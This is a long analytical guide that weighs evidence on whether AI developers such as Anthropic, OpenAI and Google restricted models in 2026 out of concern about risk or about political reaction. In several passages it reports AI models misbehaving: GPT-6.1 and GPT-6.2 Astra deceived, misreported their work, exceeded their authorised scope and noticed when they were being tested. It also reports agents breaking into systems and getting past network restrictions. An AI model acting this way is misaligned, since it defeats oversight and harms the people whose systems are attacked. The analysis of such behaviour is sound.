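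Limited access also protects a model from copying, because fewer customers means fewer chances to distil it. It can win business too. Anthropic's first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic gave them free credits, which cost it only the computing, and a bank that builds its security work around Mythos may stay a customer for years. Anthropic later released Claude Security, which uses its public models to search code for flaws. Organisations that had read about Mythos but could not get it were obvious buyers.

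None of this shows that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for money. General release would also have brought in a lot of revenue, perhaps more than all these gains combined. But outsiders cannot calculate the net cost of the restriction, so the lost revenue is weak evidence that Anthropic was concerned about harm.

### Whether withholding Mythos was marketing

*Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some analysts dismissed the limited release of Mythos Preview as a way to create excitement about the model. The best-known critic was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Step 6 covers the related charge that firms exaggerate danger to obtain rules that hurt their competitors.

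Altman was open to the same accusation. On 30 April he confirmed that OpenAI would offer its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to "critical cyber defenders" (*After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*). He had also warned about AI for years. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's survival. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, so marketing probably doesn't explain that warning.

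But the two companies restricted different things. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public and gave approved defenders a version with fewer guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic withheld the whole model, so Altman could have argued, without contradicting himself, that Anthropic was restricting more than the danger required. In June, Anthropic adopted an arrangement close to OpenAI's with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

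OpenAI may have made its decision because both companies had noticed a real danger, or because it wanted to copy a sales technique that had worked for Anthropic. The decision therefore does not show whether Anthropic was sincere.

Security researchers disagreed mainly about how much Mythos Preview added to existing tools. The security firm AISLE found that free, openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But its researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only that code. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code and proving they could be exploited. Anthropic said Mythos had done both by itself. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought smaller models might achieve similar results, but only with more skill and better tools.

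If Eriksen is right, skilled attackers did not need Mythos, and withholding it mainly kept unskilled people from becoming dangerous. That would reduce the benefit of the restriction without making it a publicity stunt. The overnight exploit described under Step 2 gave Anthropic reason to worry about unskilled people.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but that he expected the caution was justified in this case. He checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and found a recent fix surrounded by code about 27 years old.

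He also relied on people who maintain widely used software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been mostly worthless until about a month before, when they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, was spending hours a day on them. Neither had an obvious reason to promote Anthropic. However, these reports came from AI tools in general. They make the danger more believable, but they also suggest that attackers already had useful models, so withholding one more would give less protection.

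Anthropic could foresee the benefit of publicity, which may have affected how it announced Mythos Preview, but publicity is less convincing as the main reason for withholding the model. Anthropic said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it had adequate safeguards, and in June it did so at less than half the price. A firm selling exclusivity would have had reason to wait longer, although a planned two-stage launch would have looked much the same.

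## Step 6: examine how the firm protects itself against political scrutiny

Restricting a model is one way to avoid a political reaction. Developers also brief officials, sign voluntary commitments, invite outside evaluators, support bills, pay for lobbying and election campaigns, and warn investors that politics could hurt the business. These activities help an analyst estimate q and K in the decision rule, because a firm that works hard to avoid a reaction evidently considers it likely or damaging.

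These activities are weak evidence of motive, since most large companies lobby and a firm worried about danger would also want to talk to officials. Political protection can also replace a restriction. Suppose aD is 20, B is 100 and a ban would cost the firm 400. If restricting the model lowers the chance of a ban from 40% to 10%, that reduction is worth 120 and the firm restricts. If good relations with officials have already cut the chance to 15%, restricting lowers it by only 5 points, which is worth 20, and the firm releases the model. A well-connected firm that restricts its model anyway is therefore somewhat more likely to be worried about the danger.

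### Briefing officials before launch

A firm that briefs officials early learns what they would object to while it can still change the release. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, but Anthropic had to argue its case after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to oppose the export control.

A firm that restricts a model after a government briefing may be doing what officials want, or it may have learned of a weakness it had missed, since the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than most developers do. To tell which, an analyst needs to know what the officials told the firm. If they supplied a technical finding and the firm repeated the test, concern about danger is the better explanation. The firm was probably responding to the officials' objection if they gave no evidence for it.

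Anthropic has promised the government early access to future models, so it would now brief officials whatever it thought of a model. Its briefings are therefore weaker evidence than they were before the promise.

### Voluntary commitments and the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026, is one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

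- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies agreed to meet and work out the standards themselves. The government appoints no auditor and sets no common test. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

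This arrangement could serve as preemptive self-regulation, since legislators may see less need for a law if the companies already audit themselves. But the signatories also accepted a sentence saying that the four layers may later be written into law, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company that wanted only to prevent a law would have preferred to leave that sentence out, though it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

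The signatures don't help an analyst distinguish between the companies, because Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all signed the same text. A firm had reason to sign whether it feared a catastrophe or Congress, and refusing the president in public would have been awkward in either case. The companies' later conduct is more informative. As far as outsiders could see, companies kept their 2023 White House commitments only about half the time, so an analyst should check whether each company appoints its auditor on time and whether the auditor ever publishes a criticism.

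None of the four layers requires a company to withhold a model or turn away customers, so a developer that cites the accord to explain a deployment restriction chose that restriction itself.

### Inviting outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he proposed giving evaluators, for example from the testing organisation METR, desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could speak directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

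Besides checking the finished model, embedded evaluators would examine training and report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If such a team had worked at OpenAI in May 2026, it might have noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators verify what it does is moderately good evidence that it believes its own safety claims, because a firm that knew of serious hidden problems would take a large risk by letting outsiders look for them. The evidence is weaker if Anthropic chooses the evaluators and can end their access. Evaluators are also useful to the firm after an accident, because it can say that independent experts had access all along. Infobae objects that letting others verify Anthropic's work is different from slowing down.

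*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Their job is to check safety practices, so they may never write about why managers restricted a particular model. But they could see the emails and draft decisions that would settle the question, which makes them the most promising outside witnesses for an analyst.

### Backing bills

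A firm can support a bill because it wants the rule, because the bill is milder than the alternative, or because the rule would hurt its competitors more. One way to judge the firm's motive is to check what the bill would require beyond what the firm already does. Amodei's proposals became more demanding over about 18 months.

| Date | What Amodei asked for | What Anthropic already did | What the law would add for Anthropic |
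|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A duty to disclose how developers test powerful models and reduce major risks | Published such information | A duty to continue |
| June 2026 | Mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models | Tested its models and decided for itself whether to release them | Loss of the final decision |
| November 2026 | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may help to build its successors | Waited 14 days | 46 to 76 more days |

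The first proposal, a disclosure rule, would have required little change from Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei offered it as an alternative to a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He noted that Anthropic already disclosed the information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. He still wanted a law because companies might have less incentive to disclose as their models became more powerful. A firm could support such a rule because it expects its own good behaviour to weaken, or because it wants credit for accepting a rule it already follows.

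The second proposal soon became awkward. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) appeared on 10 June, and two days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic objected, but this does not make the proposal insincere, because Amodei had asked for mandatory tests and Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. Still, the episode shows that a power to block models could seriously harm Anthropic.

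#### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November sets out five principles for a federal law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarises them:

1. Companies would assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous.
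3. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
4. The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.
5. The law would limit the pace of the most powerful models, preferably by forbidding companies to train or deploy a model above a set level of ability without adequate safeguards.

Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and compliant companies to remain liable for damage. Both conditions are evidence against the suspicion that he was seeking legal protection. A firm that mainly feared lawsuits would prefer something like Ball's proposal, which offers protection from liability in return for oversight.

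Later that day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay arguing for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Under their plan, a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level of ability before moving to the next, starting with showing that people can monitor and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI proposed to measure ability by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders could not easily compare their figures.

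OpenAI's plan is less informative about motive because it leaves out what the government would do and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did ask for common standards, so that a company that takes longer over safety does not lose out to faster competitors. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that OpenAI called its September pause in training costly for this reason. A company worried about danger would want such standards, but so would one that had already fallen behind and hoped to slow everyone else.

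Both essays appeared when a law had become more likely, which The Business Times attributes to large Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern. Under the theory of preemption, a firm that expects a law can still gain by shaping it. This may partly explain the timing, but Amodei had asked for mandatory testing five months before the elections.

He had also taken some steps before any law required them, including the 14-day wait and a delay in training Anthropic's next model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

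### Lobbying and election spending

An analyst should compare a firm's lobbying with its chief executive's essays, because lobbyists can ask for things that the executive would not publish. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to UA.News, which cites Semafor, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists then publicly promised to revise it, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws. In his essay the following month, Amodei insisted that federal rules should be a minimum that states could exceed.

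If the draft would have overridden stricter state laws, Anthropic either changed its mind, had been asking for something more convenient in private, or offered a concession to win votes, a normal part of passing a bill. The public promise to revise the draft came only after the leak, so the original text is stronger evidence of what Anthropic wanted than the final position.

Election spending shows which politicians a firm wants in office. If a firm calls for strict rules but funds candidates who oppose them, the funding is better evidence of what it wants than its speeches are. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it had backed political groups and expected to continue. An analyst would need to list the recipients and their positions on AI before drawing a conclusion. Even then, the spending would show which laws Anthropic wanted but provide little evidence of why it blocked biology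 requests or limited access to Mythos Preview.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a special interest gains influence over what the state does, usually at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI is vulnerable to it. Lawmakers know they do not understand the technology, so they ask people who do, many of whom work for the companies the law would regulate.

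David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint about the November proposals. As quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let established firms write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

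The argument depends partly on the size of the firms. A rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take about 0.14% of Anthropic's revenue, which was about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to thezvi. The same rule would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million. Anthropic could therefore sincerely ask for a binding rule on itself and still gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

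Other critics worry about nearly the opposite. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper about public comments to regulators, cites two works on the subject. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, examines regulatory capture in AI governance. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, concerns the use of "AI safety" against regulatory oversight.

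A firm that wants to burden its rivals should support strict laws that impose high fixed costs, while a firm that wants to escape oversight should prefer voluntary promises and weak laws. An analyst has to decide in advance which kind of capture to test for. Otherwise, support for either strict or weak laws will seem to confirm the charge of capture, and nothing the firm does could count as evidence against it.

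Amodei acknowledged the accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when critics called this capture. The firms' main answer is that they are asking for rules that bind themselves. How good an answer this is depends on the rule:

- Compulsory audits fit the charge fairly well, because an audit may cost a small developer almost as much as a large one. The objection loses force if the law covers only the most powerful models.
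- The waiting period fits it badly. In Anthropic's own version, only a model that advances the frontier has to wait. A rival that is merely catching up would not, so the rule would shorten the leader's advantage.
- The power to ban a release could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on who runs the agency. After June 2026 the company had good reason to expect that officials might use it against Anthropic first.

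UA.News reports a different reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok. He argues that regulatory capture usually takes years and happens mostly out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely suspicious of the industry. This makes it harder for a firm to obtain a law that obviously favours it. His argument is less reassuring about the technical details an agency would settle later, when fewer people are watching.

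The November proposals only weakly support the claim that Anthropic wants rules mainly to hurt its rivals, because several of the proposals would cost Anthropic more than they would cost most competitors. But Anthropic's preferred rules suit a rich company that already has auditors, classifiers and lawyers.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. US securities law requires the company to disclose important risks, and investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or a serious omission. Managers therefore have less freedom to play down a problem in an S-1 than in a speech.

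The same liability also makes many of the warnings uninformative. Omitting a risk is more dangerous to the company than including an unnecessary warning, so its lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

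Suppose 95% of firms that seriously fear regulators mention regulation as a risk, as do 80% of other firms. The likelihood ratio for that mention is only about 1.2. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second describe a specific way officials might single them out, the ratio for that description is 5. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an analyst should skip general warnings and look for details that another company could not have copied.

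Anthropic's list was unusually long, taking up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 of 277. Some of the difference comes from Anthropic's disputes with the government, which other developers do not have to disclose.

#### The warning of political backlash

Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The risks it listed were investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also said officials might take action against it that they would not take against similar rivals. The filing does not name Trump or his administration.

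This passage is specific enough to show that Anthropic's managers and lawyers considered a political reaction a material threat to the business, so qK was not close to zero when they made decisions in late 2026. They could also cite past losses. A draft that Reuters saw earlier mentions the export controls of June and the president's order in February that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, and warns of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)).

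However, in the reaction Anthropic described, it would be punished for speaking out about safety. A firm that feared only that reaction would talk less about danger and perhaps restrict its models less. Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep speaking about AI policy, which suggests it had another reason for doing so.

Anthropic also said in the filing that a serious incident at any leading developer, even one not involving Anthropic's models, could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The prospect of such a reaction would encourage Anthropic to restrict its models, but this can reduce only part of the risk because it does nothing to prevent an accident at OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic therefore has a selfish reason, in addition to any concern about harm,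 to want rules that bind everyone.

#### Judging whether a model is safe to release

Anthropic was frank in the filing about the limits of its tests. In the September draft, it said that models may notice when they are being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In the published version, it added that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

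Anthropic also said that it might discover some abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It promised to keep testing models before release but did not guarantee that its safeguards would work, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

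These statements affect how an analyst should read the evidence from Step 2. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety, and a developer has a better reason to restrict a model whose dangers it cannot rule out. Anthropic has now stated this view in a document over which investors could sue it. If it later restricts a model because tests were inconclusive, nobody can fairly say that it invented the problem to justify the restriction.

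The filing also gives a reason Anthropic might release a model despite such doubts. New models drive its revenue, and it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic is saying that B is large. The filing does not show how Anthropic would weigh an inconclusive test against a delayed launch, which an analyst would most like to know.

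Readers disagreed about the document's tone. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to sell shares, while thezvi thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. They disagreed because they were comparing the warnings with different things. The warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but restrained compared with Anthropic's own essays. The restraint may be more revealing, because it suggests the company did not want shareholders to expect large sacrifices for safety.

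Warnings about danger don't necessarily make the shares harder to sell, either. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, said of Amodei's September essay that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for" (TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). A long list of dangers may reassure investors who agree with her.

### Pressure to loosen restrictions

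Officials can also punish a firm for restricting its models too much. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security.

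The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. By mid-June, before either ruling, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was boasting that he had thrown the company out "forever".

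Under this kind of pressure, qK is negative because the restriction provokes the reaction. Suppose that keeping the two limits costs Anthropic 20 in lost contracts and creates a 50% chance of a punishment costing 120. The firm will keep the limits only if it values them at more than 20 + 60 = 80, compared with more than 20 if there were no threat.

Fear of the government therefore cannot explain why Anthropic kept these limits, which makes them some of the best evidence that the company will maintain a restriction for its own reasons. Its conduct after February is stronger evidence than the original refusal, because it may not have expected so harsh a response when it first refused. Once the punishment had begun, Anthropic knew the consequences of keeping the limits and went to court instead of dropping them.

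Other audiences may still have influenced Anthropic. It recruits people partly through its reputation for responsibility, and Amodei has described asking new employees to tell rival companies which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Some staff and customers might have left if Anthropic had agreed to help with mass surveillance. By the definition used here, a limit that Anthropic kept only to avoid a public outcry would be reaction-driven, even though the limit angered the president. The dispute also concerns two uses that many people find objectionable in principle, so it is weaker evidence of why Anthropic blocks requests about toxicology.

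An analyst who relies on public disputes will hear more often about firms that refuse political demands than about firms that give in, because a refusal can lead to a lawsuit and months of news coverage, while giving in may only require changing a contract clause. To find firms that gave in, the analyst can compare dated copies of a developer's usage policies, especially from before and after an official complained, and check whether government customers have different terms. If a limit disappeared soon after a threat, without any new test result or safeguard, the developer probably removed it because of political pressure.

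### What internal records can establish

An analyst who has only public statements must guess what managers believed. Internal records can replace some of these guesses. A sales forecast helps to establish B, and a test report helps to establish D. A lawyer's estimate of a likely fine, or a lobbyist's estimate of a bill's chances of passing, is direct evidence of the reaction the firm expected.

Meta's chatbot guidelines, described under Step 3, show how useful internal documents can be, because no public statement would have revealed what the guidelines permitted. Altman's memo to staff about GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of what he privately thought, since a chief executive can expect such a memo to reach the press.

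The most informative record would show managers comparing several options before choosing. If they rejected a cheaper safeguard because it would not satisfy a senator, the expected political reaction determined the form of the restriction. If they chose limited access before anyone mentioned politics, and only later asked the communications staff how to present it, concern about harm is the more likely reason. Such a record is also harder to fake than an announcement, provided the people who wrote it did not expect outsiders to read it.

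Leaks and lawsuits reveal only some of the firm's documents. A person who leaks a document usually wants to make a point, and a lawyer who quotes one in a complaint certainly does. One employee's cynical email may not reflect the decision-makers' reasons. The analyst should look for the final decision paper, establish who approved it, and check whether the firm followed it.

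## Step 7: weigh the signs together

The signs from the earlier steps rarely all agree. To combine them, the analyst needs two explanations that exclude each other and cover every case. A restriction is risk-driven if the developer would have imposed it in about the same form without expecting an outside reaction, and reaction-driven if not. "Either motive enough" therefore counts as risk-driven, and "both needed" counts as reaction-driven.

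The analyst still has to account for government orders and commercial gains first, and should mention any commercial motive that remains. Otherwise, a restriction that a firm imposed only to make money would look like a response to risk.

### The signs and how far to trust them

| Sign | If risk-driven | If reaction-driven | Strength | What can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | The model crossed a threshold set before the test | No threshold, or one changed shortly before | Moderate | The firm writes its own rules |
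| Outside tests | Independent testers find the same danger | They find little that is new | Weak, since they test the model and not the motive | Easy tests |
| Start date | The firm acts before outsiders know of the danger | The firm knows for months and acts after a news report | Strong if records date the firm's knowledge, otherwise weak | A firm that expects a leak |
| End date | A repair or a new test result comes first | A settlement or a dropped bill comes first | Moderate | A "repair" timed to suit the politics |
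| Regional difference | The same limits everywhere | Limits only where a law applies | Strong for a difference, weak for none | One strict law applied worldwide |
| Requests blocked | Hard steps of an attack | Alarming words | Moderate | A crude classifier |
| Net cost | The firm loses more than it gains | The restriction is cheap | Weak unless outsiders can calculate the gains | Hidden commercial benefits |
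| Official pressure to loosen | The firm keeps the limit and accepts the punishment | The firm drops the limit | Strong | Fear of losing staff or customers |
| Internal records | Managers chose the limit before anyone mentioned politics | Managers rejected a cheaper safeguard that would not satisfy officials | Strong | Selective leaks |

A weak sign is at most twice as likely under one explanation as under the other. A moderate sign is two to five times as likely, and a strong sign is more than five times as likely. These ranges are rough because nobody has measured how often each sign appears in cases where the motive is known.

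### From signs to odds

Odds compare the probabilities of the two explanations. If a restriction has a 75% chance of being risk-driven and a 25% chance of being reaction-driven, the odds are 3 to 1. Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each sign

The prior odds are what the analyst believes before looking at the signs, based for example on the developer's earlier restrictions. The posterior odds are what the analyst should believe afterwards. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

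Suppose a developer gives its new model only to selected customers, and the analyst starts with even odds, a ratio of 1. The percentages are illustrative.

| Sign | Probability if risk-driven | Probability if reaction-driven | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model crossed a threshold published a year earlier | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The chief executive told an interviewer that the test was alarming | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
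| The developer acted before the public knew of the danger | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| A senator had criticised the developer a week earlier | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

The posterior odds are 1 × 3 × 2.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5, so there is an 88% chance that the restriction was based on a risk assessment. The senator's criticism has a ratio below 1 because it counts against that explanation.

### Counting the same evidence twice

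Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent under each explanation. That is, if the analyst assumes one explanation is true, learning about one sign must not make another more or less likely. The interview in the example does not meet this condition, because the chief executive was talking about the same test that the model had failed.

If the analyst treats the test and the interview as a single sign with a ratio of 3, the odds fall to 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3, or a probability of 75%. The chance that the restriction was reaction-driven is then 25%, about double the 12% that came from counting the test twice.

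The interview may still add a little evidence once we know about the test, and the exact method is to estimate how much. Suppose that after such a test result, 90% of chief executives would call it alarming if the restriction was risk-driven, and 75% if it was reaction-driven. The interview then has a ratio of 1.2, and the final odds that the restriction was risk-driven are 3.6 to 1, or 78%.

News coverage is probably the most common source of this mistake. Ten newspapers that repeat one interview count as one sign. Evidence of outside pressure can overlap in the same way, since a hearing, the committee's letter about it and the articles on both may come from one complaint.

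The result also depends on the prior. In the example, the corrected evidence gives a probability of 50% with prior odds of 1 to 3, and 90% with prior odds of 3 to 1. An analyst should try several reasonable priors. If the conclusion depends on which one is used, the evidence has not settled the question.

A missing document also has a likelihood ratio. If developers publish their test results in 80% of risk-driven cases and 50% of reaction-driven ones, missing results have a ratio of 20/50 = 0.4. But this only applies when a developer would normally publish something. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a missing card means little if the model was never released.

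In real cases nobody knows the percentages, so a figure such as 78% would look more exact than it is. The procedure still helps, because it makes the analyst ask how likely each sign was under each explanation and whether two signs have the same origin. The three cases below, all from the autumn of 2026, use it without numbers.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. There was no known government order or request.

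#### What OpenAI measured and published

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

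The same model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. An agent that pushes through obstacles completes more work, but it may also push through a limit that its user set on purpose. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain described this balance as difficult. OpenAI had to decide how much overreach to accept in exchange for persistence, and an expected public reaction could have influenced that decision.

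There is little public evidence about these tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a *Safety overview* (2026), which explained among other things why the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the main evidence is what Jain told the Wall Street Journal. Rai, Digital Trends and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* all draw on that newspaper's report, so these articles count as one sign. They include neither failure rates nor the score the model needed.

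OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence against its explanation. In late September OpenAI (2026) added appendices to the GPT-6 Astra system card about GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and its always-on agents, called dots. OpenAI was offering these products to customers, but it was not offering GPT-6.1 Astra.

#### The scrutiny OpenAI faced

OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. Engadget reports that a week earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its agents had also broken into Australia's Medicare system and posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites in more than 50 cases. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI had also just paused training, testing and some other uses of its most capable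 models after an agent got past its network restrictions.

This pressure doesn't separate the two explanations well. An agent that exceeds its instructions could cause another incident, so the test results gave OpenAI more reason to fear both the harm and the reaction to it.

The form of the restriction is more informative. A developer that fears criminals will misuse a model can release it only to customers it trusts. That helps much less when the danger is that the model will exceed its instructions, since it may do so while working for an honest customer. OpenAI described the second danger, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fits its stated concern better than limiting access would have.

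OpenAI probably gave up little. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, noted that GPT-6.1 already existed when GPT-6 Astra came out and that such a version could largely be trained within a week. OpenAI also kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6. It lost some weeks of sales and a possible announcement at its developer conference, but not a year's work. A developer that mainly feared bad publicity could also have accepted that loss.

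#### What replaced it

OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the problems and reward the correct behaviour in further training. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

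That weakness resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Either the shelved model was much worse, or OpenAI accepted a weakness in a later model that it had refused to accept in September. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

The evidence best supports the view that OpenAI restricted the model because of its risks, though either motive alone would probably have been enough. OpenAI named specific failures, and its response fits them. It also had a commercial reason to act, since customers do not want an agent that misreports its work. The strongest rival explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was only slightly worse than its predecessor and that OpenAI would have released it in a quieter month. In that case, neither motive alone would have led OpenAI to restrict it.

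A table of results for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, with the pass mark OpenAI had set beforehand, would change this judgement most. If GPT-6.1 failed by a wide margin and GPT-6.2 passed, the rival explanation would lose most of its support.

### Google and Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced the limits on Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and one day after Google signed the White House accord. Google said it would withhold the model from the public for now, and Digital Journal cited safety concerns as the reason in its headline.

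A general reference to safety hardly helps, because a developer would offer it under either explanation. To give useful evidence, Google would have to name a specific danger, a test result and a safeguard that was not yet ready. Argon's safety documents are the obvious place to look for these. A system card reporting that Argon had crossed a threshold would be moderate evidence that risk drove the restriction, while one describing Argon as no more dangerous than Google's earlier public models would be evidence against it.

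Google had its own reasons to expect criticism. On 18 September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding login details in a public repository in the other two. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed this after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. If Google knew about the break-ins in May, it stayed silent until a reporter asked, which would make it more plausible that fear of exposure influenced what it did 12 days after the disclosure. If it discovered them only in September, they were new evidence of danger.

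Its competitors had also made caution easier. By 30 September, OpenAI had just cancelled a launch and Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress, so a firm that withheld a model was less likely to look weak or slow than if everyone else had been releasing theirs.

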